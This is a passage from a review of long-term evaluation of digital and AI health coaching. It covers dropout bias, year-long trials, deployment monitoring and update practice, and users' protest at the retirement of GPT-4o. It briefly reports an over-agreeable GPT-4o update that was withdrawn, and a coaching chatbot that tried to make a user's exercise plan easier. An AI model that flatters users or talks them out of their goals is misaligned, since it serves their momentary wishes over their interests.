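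*Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains that this relies on two assumptions. Surrogacy means that people with the same early results can expect the same later results, whether or not they got the new feature. This could fail if the feature is a four-week team contest, because its extra 20 minutes may disappear when the contest ends. Comparability means that the relationship between early and later results in the old data also holds for the people in the new experiment. This could fail if the old data come from people who joined in January and the new users are heart patients.

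Surrogacy is especially doubtful for behaviour support because the service continues after the early measurement in week 3. It can keep helping people, or tiring them, in ways that measurement does not capture.

Hartog and colleagues try to relax both assumptions by learning from past experiments instead of past users. Using 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash, they predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects in the first 20 days. They base the prediction for a new experiment on past experiments with similar early effects. They report better predictions than competing methods, but 55 days is much shorter than a year, and few health services have run so many long experiments.

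Sigerson and colleagues also warn that chance can create a false relationship between early and late effects. If one group happens to contain more active people, it will do better in both week 3 and month 12. A regression across many experiments would then show that early gains predict late gains, even if none of the experiments had an effect. Larger experiments reduce this problem, as does randomly splitting each experiment's participants in two and measuring the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other.

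The experts mostly prefer a simpler method, using the early value of a measure to estimate its later value. For an exercise app, active minutes in week 3 would stand in for active minutes in month 12. This often works about as well as a complicated index and is easy to understand, but it works less well for new products or radical changes.

A surrogate can also stop working once a team starts to aim for it. One expert gave the example of a company that notices people active on day 7 tend to stay, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts much about who will stay. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few are valuable for checking a surrogate.

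### When the less active people leave

Imagine an app with 100 users. Half walk 8,000 steps a day and half walk 4,000, so the average is 6,000. Over the year nobody changes how much they walk, but five of the active people and 35 of the less active ones stop using the app. The 60 who remain average

(45 × 8,000 + 15 × 4,000) ÷ 60 = 7,000 steps

The team's chart shows a gain of 1,000 steps a day, although the app has changed nothing.

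If the least active users stop recording their steps, the average can rise even when nobody walks more. *Cardiac Patients' Walking Activity Determined by a Step Counter in Cardiac Telerehabilitation* (Thorup, Hansen and colleagues, 2016) reports on 64 people with heart disease who were given step counters. Their average rose from 5,191 steps a day in the first week to 7,890 after a year. But the patients used their counters for only 160 days on average, and by month nine none of the 14 least active was still recording steps. Leaving out those 14 would by itself have raised the first week's average to about 6,130. The rest of the rise could be real improvement or more dropout, and the researchers say they cannot rule out dropout as the explanation.

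Trials often lose many of their participants. *Effect of Adding Telephone-Based Brief Coaching to an mHealth App* describes a trial with US veterans that had activity data for 357 people at the start, 230 after six months and 127 after a year. In *Effect of a Digital Health Physical Activity Program Integrating Gamification*, eight of 50 participants left before the end of the programme and another 17 during the follow-up. The average can still fall when people drop out. In the veterans' trial, average steps fell by about a quarter or more in both groups.

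Randomising people at the start does not solve the problem if the service affects who leaves. Suppose a second group of 100 similar people gets no app, everyone stays in the study, and they average 6,000 steps. Among those who remain, the app group averages 7,000 steps and the group without it averages 6,000. An app that annoyed less active people into leaving would therefore appear to have made people walk more.

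Comparing the 60 remaining users with their own first week would show that their average has not changed, since it was 7,000 then too. But this comparison excludes everyone who left, including anyone who left because they got worse.

Statistical corrections can help when the recorded data explain why outcomes are missing. *Doubly Robust Estimation of Causal Excursion Effects in Micro-Randomized Trials* (Yu and Qian, 2024) combines a model of who has missing data with a model of the outcome. The resulting estimate of a prompt's effect is reliable in large samples if either model is right. This method does not help if people take off the tracker for reasons that were not recorded.

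In that case the team should show how the result changes with different assumptions about the people who left. In the example, if the 40 who left now average 3,000 steps, the app group averages 5,400, which is worse than the comparison group. If they average 7,000, the app group is 1,000 steps ahead. Their true average is 4,500, which puts the app group at 6,000, the same as the comparison group, so the app had no effect. The team would learn more from a short survey of even some of the people who left than from another year of data on those who stayed.

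Researchers sometimes create the same bias themselves. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* uses HeartSteps I data but leaves out people who never interacted with the app, which reduces the sample from 37 participants to 27. This may be reasonable for studying how suggestions work among people who use the app, but the results would not apply to everyone who gets it.

### A measurement plan

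A team that runs an exercise app could combine these methods as follows:

1. Randomly assign new users to the full service or to a simple alternative, such as one fixed reminder a week. Keep the groups separate for a year, and do not let the algorithm learn from one group and act on the other.
2. Within the full service, keep some randomness in the prompts and record the probability of each one. Use this to estimate effects over the next 30 minutes, the next few days and, if there are enough people, the final outcome.
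3. Measure activity and wellbeing at six and twelve months in everyone who joined, including people who have deleted the app. The team could lend each person a tracker for a week. People may walk more than usual in a week when they know someone is measuring, but this should affect both groups similarly.
4. After the twelve-month measurement, give both groups the same light schedule for a month to see what they have learned.
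5. Compare everyone in the groups as first assigned, and report the result under several assumptions about the people with missing data.
6. Use the early value of the main measure for quick decisions, and check after a year whether it would have led to the right ones.

The number of people needed depends mostly on the smallest difference that matters. The table's sample sizes give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false finding, if daily steps vary between people by 3,000, which is close to the figure for Thorup's patients.

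| Difference in daily steps | People per group with a final measurement | Recruits per group if 40% are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 140 | 240 |
| 500 | 570 | 940 |
| 250 | 2,260 | 3,770 |

Adjusting for each person's step count before the trial can reduce the number of people needed, by about half if the earlier and later counts have a correlation of 0.7. Recruiting more people makes up for the precision lost when some leave, but it does not remove the bias caused by their leaving.

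Sample-size calculators for micro-randomised trials are of limited use for measuring long-term effects. The one in *Micro-Randomized Trials in mHealth* (Liao, Klasnja and colleagues, 2015) sizes trials to detect proximal effects, and a trial large enough for that may be far too small to detect distal ones. A service with 200 users should not try to estimate the lasting effect of single prompts. It can compare two whole schedules if it expects a large difference, or pool its results with those of similar services. It should also plan for some users not joining the trial, since 40% of those Drink Less invited did not consent.

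Some comparisons would be informative but unethical. Sigerson and colleagues mention that the search engine Bing once deliberately made its results worse to see how people would react over time. A health service must not do the equivalent, for example by withholding a warning about a dangerous dose. Safety messages should not be randomised. When missed treatment could cause serious harm, the team should compare two good versions of the support rather than leave one group without it. For a low-risk exercise app, giving some people a simple alternative for a year is easier to justify, particularly if they agree to it beforehand and can have the full service afterwards.

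The team also needs a rule for stopping early if one group is doing badly, and someone independent to apply it. Checking the accumulating results four times, with a 5% false-alarm rate each time, raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 13%, so each check needs a stricter threshold.

The hardest conflict is that the team most needs to hear from people who leave, and those people may have left because they wanted the app to stop contacting them. The team can ask at sign-up whether it may send two short surveys later, even if the person deletes the app. It should not contact anyone who says no, or who agrees and later changes their mind, and it should treat their results as unknown.

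## What trials lasting weeks to a year have found

Few randomised trials follow users of a behaviour support system for a full year. One that did compared an automated diabetes prevention app with human coaches. Trials of coaches built on language models have been much shorter and used models that are now at least two years old.

### A year with an automated coach

People with prediabetes have blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for type 2 diabetes. In the United States, the standard support for them is the Diabetes Prevention Program, a year-long course in which a coach helps them change how they eat and exercise. *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (Mathioudakis, Lalani and Abusamaan, 2025) tested whether an app could replace the coach. The trial ran from October 2021 to December 2024 with 368 overweight or obese adults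 with prediabetes. The researchers randomly referred 183 to the Sweetch app, which comes with a connected scale, and 185 to a remote course led by a coach. The course had 16 weekly sessions, followed by sessions every two to four weeks.

The app described in *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues, 2024) automatically collects steps, sleep, location and calendar entries, and users can log meals and weight. It uses these data to infer what is getting in the user's way, such as an overfull calendar, and sends a notification meant to help. A reinforcement learning algorithm then checks whether the user acted and adjusts later messages. Users can turn notifications off but cannot choose when or how often they arrive.

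To meet the main outcome, participants had to keep their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, below 6.5% and achieve at least one of three things: a weight loss of 5%, a weight loss of 4% with 150 minutes of activity a week, or a fall in HbA1c of 0.2 percentage points. The table includes the separate results listed in the review *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk* (Ekwunife, Nauta and colleagues, 2026).

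| Outcome | App | Human coach |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the combined goal | 31.7% | 31.9% |
| Lost at least 5% of weight | 16.9% | 20.0% |
| Lost at least 4% and did 150 active minutes a week | 12.6% | 12.4% |
| Lowered HbA1c by at least 0.2 points* | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Started the programme | 93.4% | 82.7% |
| Completed the programme | 63.9% | 50.3% |

*Among the 130 people in each group whose HbA1c was in the prediabetes range at the start.

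The review's abstract gives 12.6% and 12.4% as the combined result, but those figures are for only one of the three ways to reach the goal.

The trial was designed to show that the app was not much worse than a coach, rather than that it was better. The researchers decided in advance that the app would pass if they could rule out a shortfall of 15 percentage points. The measured shortfall was 0.2 points, and the data were compatible with a shortfall of up to 8.2 points, so the app passed. With a limit of five points it would have failed, even though its results were almost identical to the coach's.

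The app's clearest advantage was that more people started. If the coached group had started at the same rate as the app group but still dropped out at its own rate, about 57% would have completed the course instead of 50%. So roughly half of the gap in completion came from people who never began. People referred to a coach had to wait for a course to begin, while app users could start at any time.

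A bigger gap in the evidence is that everyone in the trial was offered a programme, and some people would have reached the goal without one, especially by the HbA1c route. *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* describes Alive-PD, a six-month trial in which adults with prediabetes got either an automated programme or usual care. HbA1c fell by an average of 0.26 points with the programme and 0.18 points with usual care. The drop with usual care is nearly the 0.2 points that counted as success in the Sweetch trial, where at least 27 of the app's 58 successes had not lost 5% of their weight. Alive-PD users also lost more weight than people given usual care, so an automated programme can do better than usual care for six months. But Alive-PD tested a different programme, so its results don't show how much of the 31.7% was due to Sweetch.

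It is also unclear how much the learning algorithm contributed. At the end of the year, 64 of 128 people agreed that the scale had helped them reach their goals, but only 37 said the same of the notifications, the part the algorithm personalises. Ekwunife and colleagues describe a six-month study of 1,048 adults in rural India that compared personalised messages with fixed ones and found no difference in body mass index or in the odds of being active for 30 minutes a day. The study did not assign people at random, so the groups may have differed from the start.

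According to EMJ's *AI-led Diabetes Prevention Programme Proves Unsatisfying for Patients*, a 2026 analysis of the same trial found that the coached programme scored higher on every aspect of acceptability. In the app group, 46.5% would have preferred a human coach, while 31.5% of the coached group would have preferred the automated programme. A health service could reasonably let people choose between the two, though the trial did not test whether people do better with the programme they prefer.

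The trial was largely independent of the app's maker. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Powered Diabetes Prevention Program Shows Similar Benefits to Those Led by People* (2025) states that it was publicly funded and that the programme providers, who were paid for their services, did not analyse the data.

### Did using the app more help?

Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026), in *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, looked at how 151 people in the app group used it. They left out people who had no results at 12 months or had started a medicine that could affect those results. They measured engagement as the number of days a person opened the app during the first 11 months.

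People opened the app on a median of 98 days, or about two days a week, but use varied widely. A quarter opened it on 34 days or fewer, and another quarter on 232 or more. Use fell gradually from month to month. Lalani and colleagues suggest that the novelty may have worn off or that people may have learned what they needed early on, but the number of days of use isn't enough to tell which.

The researchers then compared the third of people who used the app most, on more than 175 days, with the third who used it on 49 days or fewer. The heavy users had 2.59 times the odds of reaching the combined goal. If 25% of the light users had reached it, for example, about 46% of the heavy users would have. The 95% interval runs from 1.11 to 6.01, so the true association could be slight or very strong. The middle third did not do clearly better than the light users, and heavier use was not associated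 with more physical activity.

It is tempting to conclude that the team should get everyone to open the app more often. But there are several other explanations for the odds ratio:

- Motivated people may both open the app and lose weight, like the keen walkers in the earlier example.
- Success may lead to use. Someone who has lost two kilos has a good reason to open the app and look at the graph.
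- The groups differed in age. The heavy users had a median age of 65 and the light users 52. The researchers adjusted one analysis for starting weight, HbA1c and activity, but not for age, sex or education, because too few people had reached the goal to support a larger model.

The measure could also miss a benefit, because a notification can prompt a walk without the user opening the app. Some "light users" may therefore have had plenty of support. Lalani and colleagues present the association as a hypothesis to test and warn against reading it as cause and effect.

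The main trial offers a little randomised evidence on the same question. Being assigned to the app raised completion by 13.7 percentage points but did not improve the combined result. Ekwunife and colleagues take this as a reason to treat engagement and effectiveness as separate for now. The result supports that view less than it appears to, because even if completing a programme raised a person's chance of success by 20 points, the extra completers would have raised the group's success rate by less than three points, too little for this trial to detect. The two programmes also differed in many ways besides their completion rates.

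To test directly whether opening the app more often changes weight and HbA1c, researchers could encourage a randomly chosen group of users to open it more, in a way that does not itself change diet or exercise, and after a year compare everyone in that group with everyone else.

### Seven weeks with a nutrition chatbot

*When LLMs Can't Help*, by Li, Balloccu and colleagues (2025), describes a trial of a diet chatbot in May and June 2024. The basic version used fixed rules and templates to report on the calories and nutrients in each person's food diary. The researchers added two features built on Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model Meta had released that April. One reworded the templates to make them less repetitive. The other offered counselling. When a user described a difficulty, such as eating more under stress, the chatbot restated it, offered comfort and a more positive view of it,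 and then suggested something to try.

The researchers randomly assigned 87 participants to the basic chatbot, the reworded version, or the full version with counselling. Of the participants, 81 finished.

The full version made no consistent difference to diet or mood. Its users' calorie intake moved 3.3 percentage points closer to their goals, compared with 0.6 points for users of the basic version, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Of 18 comparisons between pairs of groups on six dietary measures, one was statistically significant. If the 18 were independent and the features did nothing, there would still be a 60% chance of at least one such result.

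Messages to the chatbot fell by about half or more in every group:

| Version | Messages per person, week 1 | Week 7 | Days of use, week 1 | Week 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.2 | 9.8 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| Reworded | 24.3 | 10.2 | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Full | 27.8 | 13.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

Li and colleagues write that every measure of engagement declined in every group, but the number of days on which people used the full version rose slightly. That rise is hard to interpret as enthusiasm, because the researchers asked participants to use the chatbot at least five times a week and paid them in weekly vouchers, and the full version also offered counselling every Friday.

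Testing such features only in the laboratory can be misleading. In an earlier test, 20 people preferred the reworded message about 65% of the time and found it more natural 72% of the time. In the trial, however, the reworded messages did not improve users' diets or clearly increase use of the system.

Some of the problems were specific to this system. The counselling feature did not use the food diary, so its advice was often generic. Many people also had trouble because the older software that interpreted their messages mishandled typos and unexpected phrasing. The trial is therefore good evidence about adding a small model to this chatbot, but much weaker evidence about what a well-built coach could do.

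### Four weeks with Bloom

Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Bloom*, tested a more capable coach. Bloom is an exercise app with weekly plans, activity tracking, notifications and a picture of a garden that grows as the user completes the plan. Its chatbot, Beebo, asks about the user's motives and obstacles, helps them write the plan and adjusts it later. Beebo ran on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o.

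In May and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 54 people to the full app or to a version without the language model. The second group had the same kinds of plans, garden and notifications, but made their plans through menus and received template messages. All participants owned an Apple Watch that had recorded their activity for the three months before the trial.

Across both groups, people walked 1,680 more steps a day than before. The share who did at least 150 minutes of activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with the language model and from 41% to 71% without it. The trial had no untreated group, so better weather, payment, frequent surveys and the participants' own wish to change could all have contributed to these increases.

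The comparison between the groups was inconclusive. The estimated increase in daily steps was 692 smaller with the language model, but the standard error was 432, so the data are compatible with anything from an increase about 1,540 smaller to one 155 larger. Activity seemed to hold up better from week to week in the language-model group, but this could also be due to chance. Jörke and colleagues did not design the study to settle either question, and say that detecting small effects would have taken hundreds of people.

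People's stated views of exercise changed more. On a five-point scale, their belief that their activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the language model and 0.8 without it. Their satisfaction with their activity rose by 1.4 points with it and 1.0 without. In interviews, people who had the chatbot described being kinder to themselves after a missed session and counting gardening as exercise. The researchers did not test the survey differences for statistical significance because they had many measures and few firm predictions, so the differences are promising but not established.

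The most important question for long-term support is whether a change in mindset leads to more activity later. Jörke and colleagues argue from theories of behaviour change that it may, but four weeks of data cannot confirm or rule this out. They call for a study lasting several months to a year.

The chatbot increased use, and people who had it spent 5.6 times as long in the app as those who did not. Daily time fell in both groups, from about seven minutes on the first day to two and a half on the last with the chatbot, and from two minutes to 12 seconds without it. The chatbot had no detectable advantage in activity, so a team that judged Bloom by engagement would have greatly overrated the language model. Participants in both groups mostly credited the plans, the garden and the notifications with keeping them on track. One person with the chatbot complained that it was "talking me out of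 doing the work" by offering to make the plan easier.

### Are there longer trials with newer models?

Both models are old by the standards of December 2026. Llama 3 8B is more than two and a half years old and was small even when it came out, and the version of GPT-4o in Bloom is two years old. Current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer of the mistakes that annoyed Bloom's users, such as repeating themselves or promising to fix a problem later when they had no way to. It is less obvious that a better model would stop people from losing interest, or that its conversations would lead them to walk more.

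Ekwunife and colleagues searched for studies of AI-driven diabetes prevention up to 3 August 2026. They found 11, of which only the Sweetch trial was randomised. Two others tested chatbots with 13 and 23 adolescents for at most about 12 weeks, and neither measured effects on health. So by that date, diabetes prevention, the field with the best year-long evidence on automated coaching, had no randomised trial of a conversational coach. Other areas of health may have one, since the search covered only diabetes risk.

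The Sweetch app adapts but, as EMJ points out, does not hold conversations. Another review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, lists the Sweetch trial under "conversational/adaptive AI", which can easily give readers the impression that it does.

In November 2026, Apple began a study that it says will examine how people use conversational health AI, including whether they trust it, how well they understand its answers and what they do about their health afterwards. AppleInsider's *Apple launches study into AI health advice* (2026) describes it as a year-long project, and Landi (2026), in *HLTH26*, reports that Apple plans to recruit 200,000 people in the United States. The study has no results yet. As Apple describes it, the study is not a trial that assigns some people to a coach and others to something else, so it could show how use and trust change over a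 year but would not by itself show whether the tools make people healthier.

A year-long trial that begins recruiting in early 2027 is unlikely to report before 2028, and its model will be out of date by then. Teams can reduce this problem by studying questions that will still matter after the model is replaced, such as whether regular conversations add anything to a plan and a tracker.

### What remains when the support stops

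None of these trials can show whether people keep their gains without the system. The last measurements in the Sweetch trial were at the end of the programme year, the two language-model trials ended when the support did, and HeartSteps I sent suggestions until the end of the trial.

It is better to keep measuring people after withdrawing the support, as Fanaroff, Patel and colleagues did in BE ACTIVE, a trial published in 2024 with 1,062 people at high risk of heart disease or stroke. Everyone got a wearable step counter and chose a step goal. For a year, some also played a game with points and levels, some could earn money by meeting their goal, and some had both. The researchers then withdrew the game and the money and measured steps for another six months. The table shows each group's advantage over people who had only the step counter and the goal.

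| Extra support | Extra steps a day during the year | Extra steps a day in the six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Game | 538 | 460 |
| Money | 492 | 328 |
| Both | 868 | 576 |

After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the group that received both was still clearly ahead in the later period, and it kept about two-thirds of its advantage. This is good evidence that some effects of a year's support can last at least six months after it ends.

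Why the 576 steps lasted is less clear. They might come from habits, such as walking to the shops without thinking about it. They might also depend on the step counter, which people had to keep wearing so that the researchers could measure their steps. If people walked more because they saw their step count, they were still getting support.

The effect might have faded in the second year even if the game and the money had continued, as people got used to them, so the loss of 292 steps does not prove that people depended on them. Testing this would have required a group that kept the support. If that group had been, for example, 800 steps ahead in the later period, 576 of those steps would have survived withdrawal and the other 224 would have depended on continued support. If its lead had also fallen to 576, stopping the support would have made no difference.

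After a year, a team can randomly choose which willing users of its own service keep their prompts and which pause them. It should look at when people are active as well as how much. If John still walks before breakfast several weeks after the prompts stop, that looks like a habit. If he walks less but starts again as soon as they return, he was relying on the prompts, which may be acceptable to him. The team also has to follow up with most people, including those who have stopped using the app.

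The effects of a support system may last longer when it teaches users something new than when it reminds them of what they already know. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* describes a trial by Ben-Yacov and colleagues with 225 adults who had prediabetes. For six months, half followed a diet that software tailored to their predicted blood sugar responses to particular meals, and half followed a Mediterranean diet. HbA1c fell by 0.16 points with the tailored diet and 0.08 with the other, and the difference persisted through 12 months of follow-up. People may have learned which meals to avoid and no longer needed the software. But the tailored programme also included a glucose monitor, feedback in an app and repeated contact, and the trial cannot separate their effects from those of the algorithm.

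### Reliance and attachment

A person who depends on a coach may be unable to plan or exercise without it, or may have become emotionally attached to it. Someone who can't manage without the coach would become less active or less confident when the support stops. Emotional attachment could be present even if the person exercises just as much without the coach.

In the largest experiment on attachment, which did not involve health coaching, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot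 and problematic use.

The randomised part of the study found little consistent difference between the voices and topics. But people who used the chatbot longer each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with others. This is a correlation, because people chose how much to use it beyond the minimum. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it, or something else, such as a bad month, could have caused both. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

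The diabetes app's engagement data have the same problem. Heavy users of Sweetch did better than light users, while heavy users of ChatGPT did worse. Neither correlation justifies concluding that the app works or that chatbots do harm, because the amount of use was not randomised.

Some participants in the Bloom study spoke warmly of its coaching chatbot, and one credited "my little Beebo" with getting them to move more. Another said, "I don't think I could have done it without the weekly plan", which suggests reliance on a feature that both groups had. People's confidence in their ability to exercise regularly did not change in either group, so there was no sign that the chatbot had weakened it over four weeks. Jörke and colleagues discuss attachment and over-reliance as risks of a friendly chatbot, but they did not measure either.

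Designers face a trade-off, because users liked Beebo's warmth and felt accountable to it, but the same qualities could encourage attachment. Designers could keep the benefit by relying more on features that do not imitate a person, such as the garden. A long trial could compare a warm coach with a plainer one and measure activity, loneliness and confidence during the support and after it ends.

### The trials compared

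| Trial | Duration | System | Comparison | Result | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathioudakis and colleagues | 12 months | Sweetch, an adaptive app without conversation, which its maker updated during the trial | Human coaches, at random | 31.7% and 31.9% reached the combined goal | How many would have reached it with no programme, or kept their gains afterwards |
| Lalani and colleagues | 11 months of use data from the same trial | Sweetch | Heavy and light users, not at random | Heavy users had 2.59 times the odds of reaching the goal | Whether more use caused the success |
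| Alive-PD, in *Artificial intelligence in prediabetes care* | 6 months | Automated emails, website and phone support | Usual care, at random | HbA1c fell by 0.26 and 0.18 points | Whether the difference lasted |
| Ben-Yacov and colleagues, in *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* | 6 months, with follow-up through 12 months | Diet tailored by software, with a glucose monitor | Mediterranean diet, at random | HbA1c fell by 0.16 and 0.08 points, and the difference lasted | Which part of the programme helped |
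| BE ACTIVE | 12 months, then 6 without the extra support | Game, money or both | Step counter and goal only, at random | With both, 868 extra steps a day, then 576 | Whether the loss came from stopping, or what would happen without the step counter |
| Li and colleagues | 7 weeks | Diet chatbot with Llama 3 8B | Versions with fewer language-model features, at random | No consistent benefit, and fewer messages in every group | What a larger or newer model would do |
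| Jörke and colleagues | 4 weeks | Bloom, with GPT-4o | The app without a language model, at random | Larger shifts in mindset, with no clear difference in activity | Whether the shifts lead to more activity later |
| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | ChatGPT, for general conversation | Voices and topics, at random | Little consistent difference, but heavier users were lonelier | Whether heavy use causes loneliness, or whether a health coach has similar effects |
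| Apple | 12 months, under way | Conversational health AI | No comparison group announced | None yet | Whether such tools improve health |

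## Updating, supervising and ending a deployment

Operators of a service that people use for years need to keep monitoring it and decide when to change it and when to end it. In a trial, researchers monitor the system closely until a set end date.

### What has to keep working

*Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team supervised Oralytics, a trial of prompts to brush teeth well. In the main trial, 70 participants each took part for 70 days. A bandit algorithm decided twice a day whether to send a prompt and updated its estimates every Sunday. It needed recent data from a Bluetooth toothbrush and the app, and these data passed through several other programs before reaching it.

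To allow for missing data, the team had the system prepare a schedule for the full 70 days instead of making one decision at a time. The schedule used current data for the first day. For the next two weeks, it used the last known brushing record and assumed that the person had not opened the app. After that, each prompt had a 50% chance of being sent, as did every prompt if the algorithm failed completely. The system stored data that arrived late or damaged but did not use them for learning.

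A coin toss is a reasonable fallback for brushing prompts. For medicine reminders, the fallback should be the fixed schedule the user agreed to.

Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025), in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm*, describe how the LowSalt4Life 2 trial handles missing data. The trial's app can notify people with high blood pressure when they arrive at a grocery store or restaurant, to help them choose lower-salt food. If the phone doesn't report the weather, the app records it as "unknown". If the trial starts in summer, the algorithm has no data on cold days when winter comes, so the app can use the probability it learned for "cool" days.

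Operators also need to log every decision. For each one, the Oralytics team stored the data the algorithm used, the probability it calculated, the decision and the outcome, along with the random seeds and code versions. Researchers need the probabilities to estimate effects later, and may not be able to reconstruct them once the code has changed. The log should also show whether each prompt reached the phone. If 20% of the prompts marked as sent never arrive, a real effect of 35 steps will be estimated as 28.

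None of the faults that these two teams describe came from the learning method itself:

- As more people joined Oralytics, the algorithm's software exceeded a limit on requests per minute and got empty replies. An automatic check emailed the engineers, who made the requests more efficient.
- Another Oralytics program stopped waiting before it had received everyone's schedule, and sent some participants a blank one. Staff noticed on a dashboard that only a small fraction of participants had any prompts scheduled. The engineers fixed the fault the next working day.
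- In LowSalt4Life 2, software updates disrupted data collection. The team's routine checks caught the problem, and the team fixed it within days.

Trella and colleagues sort faults into three levels. Red faults endanger participants' experience or the usefulness of the data, yellow faults stop the algorithm from learning or personalising, and green faults only have to be recorded for later analysis. They class the blank schedules as green, apparently because the algorithm was working properly. But the people with blank schedules got no prompts, so this was arguably the worst of the three faults. A service should rank faults by how they affect users, regardless of which program caused them. It should also keep the last valid schedule on the phone until a new one passes a basic check.

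To find faults that produce no error message, Gonzalez and colleagues grouped decisions by the intended probability of sending a notification, in steps of five percentage points, and compared each group with how often the app actually sent one. In three groups, the rate differed significantly from the midpoint of the range, which the team considered acceptable. With 20 groups, chance alone would produce three or more such differences about 8% of the time. A group's rate can also differ from the midpoint without any fault if most of its intended probabilities lie near one end of the range.

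Alerts help only if someone can act on them. At any time, one named person should be able to pause the learning, a particular message or the whole algorithm without waiting for a meeting. Pausing should move users to a safe fixed schedule, because stopping all messages could leave someone without a medicine reminder. If the algorithm updates on Sundays, as in Oralytics, that person needs to be on duty at weekends.

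### Changing a system that people rely on

Zhao recommends starting with silent deployment, in which the new version makes decisions in the background while the old one continues to serve users. This can reveal, for example, that the new version would send night-shift workers three times as many prompts, but not how people would respond to its prompts.

The team can then release the update in stages, starting with a small random group of users. A first stage without complaints is weak evidence that the update is safe. Suppose an update gives bad advice to one user in 200, and one in ten of those affected complains. A release to 1,000 people would give bad advice to about five of them, but would have only a 39% chance of producing at least one complaint.

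The team should check separately how an update affects users with unusual needs, such as wheelchair users, pregnant women and people who take insulin. It can begin with written test cases, for instance a user whose physiotherapist has banned running, and compare the advice from the old and new versions. It can then invite a few people from each group to try the update and ask them about it directly. The team should tell these people that they are testing an update and let them switch back.

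Keeping some users on the earlier version as a long-term comparison group can reveal the update's slower effects, but the team then has to maintain two versions and fix security faults in both.

Rolling back the software doesn't necessarily undo an update's effects. Suppose a new version shortens a note in the user model from "avoids running until the knee heals" to "does not run". After a rollback, the old version will read the shortened note and never suggest running again. Restoring a saved copy of the user model would fix the note, but it may also erase newer information, such as an injury the user has since reported. The team should restore the saved copy and then add back whatever the user has said since, starting with anything that affects safety.

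The team should tell users in advance about any change they would notice, and describe plainly what will be different. An urgent safety repair can't wait for a notice period, so the team should make it and explain it the same day.

### When an app changes during its own trial

The maker of the Sweetch diabetes app could update it during a year-long trial and, according to Lalani and colleagues, added nutrition tracking and a library of educational content partway through. The researchers had already finalised their survey about which features helped, so it didn't cover either addition. Participants also did not all use the same version of the app.

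The updates do not invalidate the comparison with human coaches, because the researchers assigned people at random. But the 31.7% success rate was measured across a series of versions, and a health service that buys the app today will get a later version. Comparing people who joined before and after an update would not reliably show whether the update helped, because the pandemic and the seasons changed too.

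Freezing the software for more than three years would have made the result easier to interpret but left participants with an outdated product, possibly with known faults. A better compromise is to allow safety repairs at any time, save other changes for a few planned releases, and randomise who gets each release first. If half the participants got nutrition tracking three months before the others, the trial could estimate its effect over those three months. At a minimum, the trial should record which version each person had on each day.

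### Replacing the model beneath a coach

A coach built on a language model can change character when its developer replaces the model, even if its name, its screens and the user's notes stay the same. The best-documented case involves ChatGPT, which some people used for support.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users protested, and OpenAI restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

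*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X from the first nine days of the #keep4o protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or similar tasks. One user had named the assistant Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Of the posts that described the change as "forced" or "imposed", 52% made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. But only 31 posts used such strong language, so the difference is suggestive at best.

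For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts with the same hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent. Among posts that made a specific demand, 46% called for the company to explain itself or take responsibility, 42% for access to the model, and only 12% for a fairer transition, such as more notice or a better replacement. A longer notice period alone would therefore probably not have satisfied most of these users.

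Neither study shows how many ChatGPT users minded the change, because people who didn't mind had no reason to use the hashtag. Wu also used a language model to classify the posts and has so far checked its consistency only for the reasons, in a sample of 200.

Researchers disagree about what the protest means. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests it was grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable. The posts about work and poor substitutes fit that reading less well. Users' attachment to a model also doesn't prove that it is good for them. OpenAI had withdrawn an over-agreeable update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and a provider may have sound reasons to retire a model that users love.

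A team that runs a coach can prepare for such a change in several ways.

- **Use a fixed version of the model.** Wu reports that OpenAI offered developers a version of GPT-4o that followed the one in ChatGPT, and removed it on 17 February 2026. By August it had released no fixed copy of the later behaviour. A coach built on that version would have changed whenever OpenAI changed it, and its developers could not have gone back.
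- **Test the replacement as a coach.** Run the same conversations through both models, with users' permission, and check whether the new one respects injuries, remembers goals and disagrees when it should. Ask some users to compare the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
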